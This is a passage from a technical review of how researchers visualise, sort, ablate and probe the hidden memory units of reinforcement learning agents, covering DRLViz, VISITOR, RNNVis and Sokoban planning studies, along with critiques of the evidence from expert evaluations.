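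Clusters of time steps also tend to follow the course of the episode, because consecutive steps often have similar hidden states. If a GRU unit's update gate is at 0.9, for example, its value can change by at most 0.2 in one step. The dots therefore form strands that the user can follow through time. This makes the plot easy to read, but a cluster of consecutive steps is not strong evidence that the agent has a distinct objective during them, since slow changes in memory would produce such clusters anyway.

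The projection ordering has no natural sequence of this kind, and the colours of the heat map can make it look wrong. Because DRLViz computes this order from absolute values, a bright orange row can end up next to a bright blue one. In a network that processes text, Ming and colleagues found that units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. A user who does not know about the absolute values cannot see why such rows are neighbours. Flipping the colours of one row would make the similarity visible.

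The menu may add to the confusion, because a user who has learned from the four scores to zoom in on the top rows may do the same with the projection ordering, where the interesting group could be anywhere. The experts were also probably more familiar with plots of time steps, since Jaunet and colleagues cite several earlier studies that used t-SNE to plot reinforcement learning agents' states.

However, experts in another study found a plot of this kind hard to read. In *VISITOR*, Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) presented a tool that places an agent's states on a plane and links them to a chart of its rewards. In the first round of tests, experts made little use of the plot, which they found "challenging to interpret and sometimes overwhelming". Even after a detailed explanation, most only partly understood how positions in the plot related to situations in the game.

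The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. The DRLViz experts had a demonstration first, while those who tried VISITOR explored it without one. The VISITOR plot also combined several episodes, and in two of the three tasks it combined different agents or stages of training. Metz and colleagues later added explanations and plainly named options, such as "Decision Points", a view that shows where episodes diverge. Four experts rated this view 5.5 out of 7 on average. Similar help could make a projection ordering easier to use. For example, each group of rows could have a label naming the event that its units follow most closely.

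### How much weight the study can bear

Three people are too few to establish which ordering experts prefer. If two of three randomly chosen experts use STABLE, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who would do so runs from about 9% to 99%. Even when all three agree, as they did about the zoom, the interval extends down to 29%. The specific complaints are more useful than the preferences, because one confused user is enough to reveal a misleading name or a missing explanation.

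The study also had no comparison condition in which experts used the heat map with its rows in their original order, so their success in finding units may not have been due to the sorting. In 35 minutes, an expert could have spent about 16 seconds on each of the 128 unsorted rows of one episode. With 512 units, this would fall to about 4 seconds, so a larger memory would have been a better test of the orderings.

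The study also did not measure whether the experts' interpretations were correct. The units acquired their roles through training, so no list of correct answers exists. Jaunet and colleagues could have asked a second expert to interpret the same unit independently, or tested an interpretation on episodes that the expert had not seen. Expert 3 ran the second kind of test on his own initiative and changed his mind. Jaunet and colleagues do not report similar checks for the units that Experts 1 and 2 found.

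The experts' independence is another concern, and published accounts of it conflict. The DRLViz paper describes three experts from two academic laboratories and calls Expert 1 "our primary collaborator to design and build DRLViz". The thesis repeats both statements. But in *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a short paper for a doctoral colloquium, Jaunet writes that the three came "from our lab" and took no part in the design.

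The paper and the thesis are more likely to be right about Expert 1, since they describe his role in detail and the colloquium paper mentions the experts only in passing. His praise should therefore count for less than that of the other two. The complaints about the orderings came from Experts 2 and 3, who were less familiar with DRLViz. Their complaints matter more because a collaborator on the design is the person least likely to notice that the criteria need explaining. Jaunet and colleagues do not say whether these were the same three experts who took part in their design meetings.

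### The reviewers' objection and the later versions

In the colloquium paper, Jaunet writes that early reviews of DRLViz, before its publication, called the evaluation a weak point. The reviews are not public, and he does not say whether the reviewers objected to the number of experts, their closeness to the project or the lack of a measure. He reports no complaint about the orderings.

Jaunet attributes the small number to how few people specialise in agents of this kind. He asks the colloquium panel how to design a stronger evaluation, and whether he should build more accessible tools that more people could test, even if specialists would find them less useful. He may not have to choose between the two. Interpreting a unit requires knowledge of the agent, but students without that knowledge could still test whether they can spot a row that changes colour when an item appears.

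The description of the orderings also changed. The early version of the DRLViz paper, which contains the examples with 512 units, explains the four criteria only in a table. Later versions, including the one in Jaunet's thesis, add a sentence on what ACTIVATION, CHANGE and SIMILAR show. They give no reason for the addition, which may or may not have been a response to the experts or reviewers.

The addition would only partly have helped the experts. It leaves out STABLE, which two of them used, and its description of SIMILAR does not match the formula. The projection ordering gave them the most trouble, but the text still only names the method and refers to the handwriting study it came from.

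Other changes make the claims more modest. The early version states that experts should end up able to explain most of the behaviours the agent has learned. Jaunet drops this statement in the thesis and presents the experts' findings as hints for hypotheses, to be tested outside DRLViz, for example with statistics. He also changes one design goal from identifying the units tied to a behaviour to filtering them, which more fairly describes what an ordering can do for the user.

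### Expert tests of similar tools

Other tools for inspecting a network's internal values have had similar evaluations. The four evaluations below differ in how many people took part and whether their answers could be judged right or wrong.

| Tool | Participants | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRLViz | 3 researchers, including the agent's designer | Explore one agent freely for 35 minutes | Comments and open questions |
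| DynamicsExplorer | 1 researcher, the agent's designer | Work through use cases with the tool's developers | Informal comments |
| RNNVis | 2 researchers and 2 graduate students | Explore two text networks and guess which performs better | Correct guesses and comments |
| VISITOR | 8 experts over two rounds | Three tasks on Atari games, about 20 minutes each | Counts of correct findings and ratings out of 7 |

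The table leaves out DRLIVE because Wang and colleagues mention its expert tests in their abstract without giving the number of participants or a score.

The expert who had built the agent for the tilting maze worked with He and colleagues on DynamicsExplorer. The expert thought that the tool made it much easier to diagnose the agent, particularly by comparing patterns in its memory. His main criticism was that he had to find the patterns himself. He would have preferred an overview of what each part of the memory stores, which sorting the rows by variance evidently did not provide. The expert also wanted a view of the cell state, the LSTM's longer-term memory.

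The clearest practical benefit of DynamicsExplorer, the faster retraining that cured the overshooting, came from the view that groups the ball's paths. That view, not the heat map of the hidden units, is where He and colleagues found the troublesome starting position. When a tool has several linked views, its measured success therefore doesn't necessarily show that its display of the hidden units helped.

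The same caution applies to RNNVis, which pairs groups of units with the words they respond to. In Ming and colleagues' test, four people compared two networks that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative. The network trained on about three positive reviews for every negative one was 88.6% accurate on test reviews, while the one trained on balanced data was 91.9% accurate. All four people correctly guessed which network was better.

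If all four participants had guessed at random, they would all have been right one time in 16. More importantly, they could get the answer from the words alone, as they noticed that the better network's display contained more strongly negative words, such as "rude" and "worst". This is a sensible way to use RNNVis, but it does not show that they understood the groups of units. One participant initially mistook the groups for different layers of the network. Someone reading a sorted heat map could make a similar mistake, because a band of similar rows can look like a separate part of the network even though its units may have come from anywhere in the original order.

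VISITOR had the most thorough evaluation of the four. Six experts tested the first version, and two of them returned with two newcomers to test the second. Metz and colleagues counted how many experts discovered particular facts about the agents:

- All eight identified important events in Breakout, such as the ball breaking through the wall of bricks. Six noticed that the agent narrowly missed some balls it should have reached, and six correctly suggested always choosing the most probable action to prevent some of these misses.
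- Five experts did the task on the submarine game Seaquest. Four of them found that more experienced agents had learned to surface for oxygen, but only two realised that the agent first had to collect divers.
- In Ms. Pac-Man, all six experts counted for this task identified why the agents stopped collecting rewards.

These counts are informative because they include failures, such as the three experts who missed the role of the divers. They also depend on facts that Metz and colleagues could check by watching the game. To make a comparable list for a DRLViz agent, researchers would have to know what its units store, which is what the experts are trying to find out.

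The counts do not record which view led to each discovery. In Seaquest, only two experts first noticed the surfacing through the plot of states, and the chart of rewards already showed the improvement. The ratings are harder to interpret because both the raters and the tool changed between rounds. The average rating for comparing two agents rose from 4.4 out of 7 in the first round to 6.0 in the second, but the second figure comes from only two people, both new to the tool.

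VISITOR's experts, interviewed before they saw the tool, also generally did not expect much benefit from looking at individual units' activations, and Metz and colleagues designed the tool to show how similar whole states are instead. These experts worked with many kinds of agents and tasks, so they may have had less reason than the DRLViz experts to look for individual flags. Still, their scepticism is a reason to test whether sorting single units helps people before adding more ways to sort them.

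### A test with known answers

Because there is no list of correct answers, researchers could test the orderings by putting artificial units into a real recording. They could replace a few rows in the heat map of a 128-unit agent with made-up time courses. One row might switch when the agent collects the green armour, another might drift steadily throughout the episode, and others might fluctuate at random. Participants would then look for the row that switches at the pickup, with the rows in their original order, sorted by a score or arranged by a projection.

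A simple measure is the number of rows a participant examines before finding the right one. In a random order, someone reading from the top would reach a single target after 64.5 rows on average, or one of two equally good targets, like Expert 1's pair, after 43. An ordering is useful for this task if it brings the number well below these values and people also find the unit faster. Speed needs its own measurement because people can spot a sharp change of colour without reading every row.

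Such a test would need more than three participants, but still a manageable number. Suppose half the participants find the unit without sorting and 80% find it with sorting. If each person sees only one version, about 39 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer would be enough if each person worked through several heat maps. Most participants could be students, since the task only requires recognising a pattern.

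The test should also count false alarms, using the mismatched pairs of episodes described earlier. If participants often report flag units even when the heat map and the derived metrics come from different episodes, the display misleads people easily. An ordering that makes real flags easier to find might also make coincidences more convincing, because it puts the best matches at the top. SIMILAR and the event orderings are particularly prone to this because they select units that match the chosen interval or event.

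## Testing whether the top-ranked units matter

A unit can stand out in a sorted heat map and follow an event closely without affecting what the agent does. DRLIVE lets researchers perturb the input to see what a unit responds to. To test whether the agent needs certain units, researchers can ablate them by fixing them at some value while the agent runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. The main ablation test of a DRLViz ordering suggests that the agent had many spare units, but it does not show that the top-ranked units were the important ones. Agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban provide better evidence that parts of a memory can be both readable and important.

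### Switching units off with a mask

Jaunet and colleagues remove units by multiplying the hidden state by a mask m, which contains a 1 for each unit to keep and a 0 for each unit to remove:

h'_t = m ⊙ h_t

The agent then chooses its action from h'_t. The trained weights stay the same, so the test needs no retraining, but it needs new episodes because a different action leads to a different next image.

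The result also depends on where the mask applies. If the network receives h'_t as its previous state at the next step, a masked unit can neither store information nor influence other units. If only the last layer receives h'_t, the unit can still do both and loses only its direct effect on the action, so a unit that acts through other units would wrongly seem useless. Jaunet writes that he zeroed the units "before going any further in the model's decision process" and that they then conveyed no information. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the mask also affected the next step.

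### Half of a 512-unit memory

For the test, Jaunet and colleagues used the health gathering agent with 512 units. They kept the 256 units with the highest ACTIVATION, set the rest to zero and averaged the results over 100 episodes:

| Units kept | Steps survived | Medical kits | Poison vials | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 503.98 | 37.56 | 4.28 | 81.47 |
| Top 256 by ACTIVATION | 493.92 | 37.88 | 4.66 | 81.61 |

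The reduced agent survived 2% fewer steps, a gap of about 1,000 steps over 100 episodes. Four extra deaths, each halfway through an episode, would explain that gap. The agent also picked up 9% more poison, and Jaunet noticed in the replays that it moved slightly more erratically. The table gives only averages, so these small differences could be due to chance.

Jaunet and colleagues suggest that at least 256 of the units are not essential, which is a reasonable reading for this task. But they did not test an agent that kept a random half of its units, or the bottom half. If a random half had done equally well, the result would not be due to choosing units by ACTIVATION.

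ACTIVATION also has a built-in advantage in this test. Setting a unit to zero changes its value at each step by |h_(t,i)|, and ACTIVATION is the sum of these changes. Keeping the top half therefore disturbs the recorded hidden states less, by this measure, than keeping any other half. Since fewer than 50 of the 512 units were highly active throughout an episode, many of the removed units were probably already close to zero most of the time. The test shows that the agent can do without its least active units, which is useful for making a memory smaller. To find out whether the top units matter, one would remove the top 50, for example, and compare the damage with that from removing many random sets of 50.

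### Thirteen units out of 32

Memory Reduction, the online version for lay readers, lets users remove units from the 32-unit k-items agent and watch where it goes in a single episode. The goal is to finish the episode in as few steps as the intact agent.

The page first describes agents with randomly chosen units removed. Some turn away from an item they should collect, go in circles or skip items, while others succeed. According to Jaunet, how badly they fail depends on which units are missing, not on how many. He gives no counts, but this is the closest the work on DRLViz comes to a random comparison. It suggests that the choice of units matters more in a small memory than one would expect from the half-memory test.

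The reader can then keep the top half or top quarter of an ordering. The best result with the fewest units came from keeping the top eight by CHANGE. The agent almost reached the last item before time ran out. Jaunet then hand-picked five more units because they were active near the end of the intact agent's episode. With these 13 units, about 40% of the memory, the agent completed the episode.

The five added units may have been flag units, though nobody has tested this. CHANGE tends to rank flag units low, and a record of the items already collected would be most useful near the end. There are also 42,504 ways to choose five units from the remaining 24, and Jaunet chose his after looking at the same episode he used for the test. He accepts that the result needs checking on many episodes.

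He suggests training an agent with a large memory, using ablation to estimate how many units it needs, and then training a new agent of that size. This would save computing time, whereas masking units does not, because the network still computes them. But the new agent would learn its own units from scratch, so the estimate is only a starting point.

### Why zero is a doubtful replacement

Zero is not a neutral value for every unit. Unit A in the five-unit example stays at 0.9 throughout the episode, so it carries no information about what is happening. Suppose its output weight is 2 for "left" and zero for the other actions. It then adds a constant 1.8 to the score for "left", which makes the odds of turning left about six times as high. The rest of the network has learned to work with this constant, so removing it by setting A to zero could change the agent's behaviour considerably. A would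 then look like an important piece of memory.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by replacing a unit's values with their average from normal runs. A then keeps its 0.9, and the test correctly shows that nothing depends on its changes. Using the average also removes the advantage that ACTIVATION has when the replacement is zero. The values now change by a total of 4.8 for B, 3.0 for C, 1.2 for E and nothing for A and D, so the flag unit, B, changes the most.

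Dai and colleagues studied two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, that had to reach a target seen through a camera. They trained some agents with domain randomisation, randomly changing the simulation's colours and textures so that the agent learns to cope with unfamiliar scenes. Each agent had an LSTM layer. To test whether the agents used this layer's memory, they fixed its hidden and cell states at their averages.

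The agents trained without randomisation hardly needed their memory. Without memory of earlier steps, their success rates fell by 1 percentage point for Fetch and by 5 to 8 points for Jaco. The agents trained with randomisation lost 16 to 33 points. For example, a Fetch agent that also received its joint positions fell from 99.7% to 83.8%, and one with only the camera fell from 98.3% to 65.8%. A heat map of the unrandomised agents' hidden states could still have contained clear patterns, even though those agents would have behaved almost the same without memory.

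The health gathering agent needs a similar test. All the information from the current image also has to pass through its hidden state, so the researcher would hold only the previous state constant and let the network compute the new one:

h_t = f(average h, x_t)

If the agent still survived for about 500 steps, the task would need little memory. The half-memory result would then mainly describe how many units the agent needs to process the current image.

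Replacing a flag unit's value with its average also has a weakness. B is at -0.8 for half the episode and at 0.8 for the other half, so its average is zero, a value it never takes. The rest of the network may react to zero in ways it never would in a normal episode. Copying the unit's values from a different episode, chosen at random, keeps each value realistic, but it can still produce combinations of values across units that never occur together.

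### Two copies of the same flag

Removing one unit at a time can miss important units if others do the same job. Suppose the agent has two copies of B, each with an output weight of 2 for "left", and the score for "right" is 1. After the item appears, each copy is at 0.8 and adds 1.6 to the score for "left". The total is 3.2, so the agent turns left. Removing one copy lowers the score to 1.6 and the agent still turns left, but removing both lowers it to zero and the agent turns right.

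Both copies of a duplicated unit have the same ACTIVATION and the same correlation with the item, so both rank high. Ablating either one alone changes no decision, so a researcher who tested only single units would conclude that neither matters. The two similar flag units that Expert 1 found may be a real example. Jaunet and colleagues cite them as a possible sign of redundancy but did not test this by ablating them separately and together.

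The obvious remedy is to remove units in groups, but the number of combinations grows quickly, as Dai and colleagues point out. A memory of 128 units has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 sets of three. At 100 episodes per test, the pairs alone would take more than 800,000 episodes. A projection ordering can reduce the number of tests because it tends to put copies of a unit close together. If the 128 units form 20 groups, the researcher can remove each group and then each of the 190 pairs of groups. This will miss some cases, because two units with different time courses can still compensate for each other's removal.

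Dai and colleagues saw likely redundancy in the network's image-processing layers. Zeroing one convolutional filter at a time barely affected the Fetch agents, although an agent without any filters could not see the target. The Jaco agents were more sensitive. One had a filter that seemed dead because an image optimized to excite it came out almost black, but removing it lowered the success rate from 81% to 72%. A unit or filter that looks inactive in a picture may therefore still matter.

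### Facts spread over many units

A more serious objection to all the orderings is that an agent may spread a fact across many units. Suppose all 128 units shift up by 0.05 if the agent has collected the green armour and down by 0.05 if it hasn't, while each unit also fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the armour has been collected half the time, each unit's correlation with this fact is only about 0.16. Averaging the units cancels most of the fluctuations, so the average has a correlation of 0.88. No ordering of the rows would reveal the fact, because no single row shows it clearly.

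The average is one example of a direction in the hidden state: a set of weights, one per unit, that turns the whole vector into a single number. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such directions from labelled examples. For each possible answer k, it computes a score

l_k = w_k · h

by multiplying each unit's value by a learned weight and adding up the results. The highest score gives the probe's answer. If the probe works on episodes that it was not trained on, the hidden state contains the information, however many units share it.

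A probe can succeed even if the agent does not use the information, because the direction may only be correlated with something else that drives the behaviour. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researcher can add w_k to the hidden state while the agent runs, which pushes the memory towards answer k, and see whether the agent acts as if the answer were k.

### Changing an agent's plan in Sokoban

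Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied both steps to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Unlike the agents in DRLViz, this agent sees the whole board, and its memory is mainly of interest because the agent could use it to work out a plan.

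The network has three convolutional LSTM layers and updates all of them three times before each move. Each layer's cell state has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of 64 units, one for each square of the board. The network uses the same weights to compute every unit in a channel. The three cell states together have 6,144 units, far too many to display in one row each. The channels are numbered arbitrarily, like the units in a GRU, but the arrangement of the squares matters because the convolutions pass information between neighbouring squares. A researcher can therefore draw each channel as a small map of the board.

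Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Each probe chose between four directions and "never" using only the 32 numbers in the cell state at that square, so it had 160 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones that received the board instead of the cell state, so the network must have done much of the computation needed to predict the moves. Adding the cell state at the eight neighbouring squares barely improved the predictions, which suggests that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square.

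To see whether the agent followed this plan, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route. They added the direction for "never" at squares along the short route and the direction for the first move of the long route at its starting point. The intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. For comparison, they also added random directions of similar length. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each type, averaged over five probes:

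| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probes' directions clearly had a specific effect, especially in the third layer. However, random directions also redirected the agent in about 30% of attempts, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points across the five random sets. A change in behaviour after an intervention is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chosen direction matters.

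*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) judges automated research using a checklist on planning in reinforcement learning agents that closely follows these findings. The checklist requires that a probe can recover plans from the cell states one small area at a time, with accuracy substantially above an appropriate baseline.

### Channels that need no probe

The success of probes does not prove that information is always spread out. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another Sokoban agent with the same architecture and found that they could read much of its plan from individual channels. For example, one channel is active at the squares from which a box will later be pushed right.

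The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by eye and sorted them into groups. Of the 59 "path channels", 20 are for the movement of boxes, 10 are for the movement of the agent and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight hold the immediate next action, eight mark targets and other objects, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

Taufeeque and colleagues ablated a channel by setting its previous value to zero and letting the network recompute the channel from the latest observation. This erases what the channel has stored over a longer time but keeps its response to the current board, so its values stay closer to normal than under a permanent mask. Ablating the 59 path channels lowered the share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved by 57.6%, relative to the intact agent. Ablating the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because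 the path group is larger, they also ablated random sets of 37 path channels, which still lowered it by 41.3%.

The half-memory test needed this comparison, which supports the grouping well but does not mean that the other 37 channels are unimportant. The channels for the next action have little to store from one step to the next, so this ablation hardly affects them. But when Taufeeque and colleagues changed these channels' values directly, they could make the agent take a different action in about 99% of cases.

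Taufeeque and colleagues used the same kind of intervention to compare channels with probes. Changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% for a probe of box movement. For the agent's movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They argue that probes also give weight to channels that are only correlated with the plan, which makes the probes good at predicting but worse at steering. The results for the agent's movement support this argument, but the difference for boxes is within the margins of error. These scores cannot be compared directly with those of Bush and colleagues, who tested whether an agent would follow a different route through a whole level.

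The two studies also examined different vectors, with Bush and colleagues probing the cell state and Taufeeque and colleagues reading the hidden state. Fixing the cell state at its average at the start of every step made the second study's agent fail about 21% of the levels it otherwise solved, while fixing the hidden state in the same way left it unable to solve any. This check is worth running before sorting an LSTM's units, because the vector that is easier to read may not be the one the agent depends on most.

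### Finding readable channels automatically

Inspecting 96 channels by eye is feasible for one agent but slow for several. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore scored each channel in four more separately trained agents by how well it predicted future moves. The score, AUC, is the probability that the channel is more active at a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than at one where it will not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. They tried both signs of each channel, since the sign is arbitrary, and kept channels that scored above 0.95.

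This is an event ordering with a cut-off, and it worked reasonably well. On the agent labelled by hand, it found all the channels in one of the two next-action groups and three of the four in the other. For the box and agent channels, its F1 score, which combines missed channels and false alarms, was 73.7%. It found 28 to 36 planning channels in the four new agents, compared with 38 in the original. Training this architecture on Sokoban therefore seems to produce readable channels regularly, and scoring single channels against the right event can find many of them.

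Channels that look like copies may not be redundant. The original agent has six channels for pushing boxes down, some for moves within about 10 steps and others for moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is complete. Removing that channel might have no effect on a level where the boxes' paths never cross, so whether two similar units appear interchangeable depends partly on the episodes used for the ablation. Taufeeque and colleagues give a second reason for having several channels per direction. Information can travel only one square per convolution, and extra channels in different layers let a plan spread faster.

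The researchers also used their understanding of the channels to fix a failure. The agent could solve a zigzag level on boards up to 15 by 15 squares, but on larger boards the activity marking the planned path faded before the path was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2 made this activity last longer, and the agent then solved these levels on boards up to 25 by 25. This supports their interpretation more strongly than a match between a channel and an event would, because they used the interpretation to predict the effect of changing the network.

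The channels are still only partly readable. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from the board and the agent's future moves. The average correlation was 66% for the box channels but only 48% for the combined channels, slightly higher than the 40% for unlabeled channels. They also warn that other architectures, including an ordinary LSTM, may learn something different. A convolutional network ties each unit to a square of the board, which probably makes its memory easier to read than that of a GRU whose 128 units have no fixed position on the board.

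### Comparing a probe with the best single unit

For the k-items agent, a researcher could test directly whether an ordering of single units is enough. They would choose a label, such as "green armour collected so far", and train a probe to predict it from all 128 units. They would also find the single unit that best predicts the label, then compare the two on new episodes. If the single unit does almost as well as the probe, the fact can be read from that unit alone, and an event ordering should put that unit near the top. If the probe does much better, the information is spread over several units.

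The comparison needs many more than the 20 episodes recorded for the expert tests, because each episode contains at most one pickup of the green armour and a probe with 128 weights could fit 20 pickups by chance. The comparison also needs a baseline probe that receives only the step number, to show how well elapsed time alone predicts the label.

Sorting the units by the size of their weights in the probe is unreliable. If two units are copies of each other, the probe can divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing its answers, so one copy may rank first and the other near the bottom. A more useful next step is to add the probe's direction to the hidden state before the agent has found the green armour. If the agent then starts looking for the red armour, the agent is using the stored fact. The researcher should repeat the test with random directions of the same length,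 and again by changing only the best single unit.
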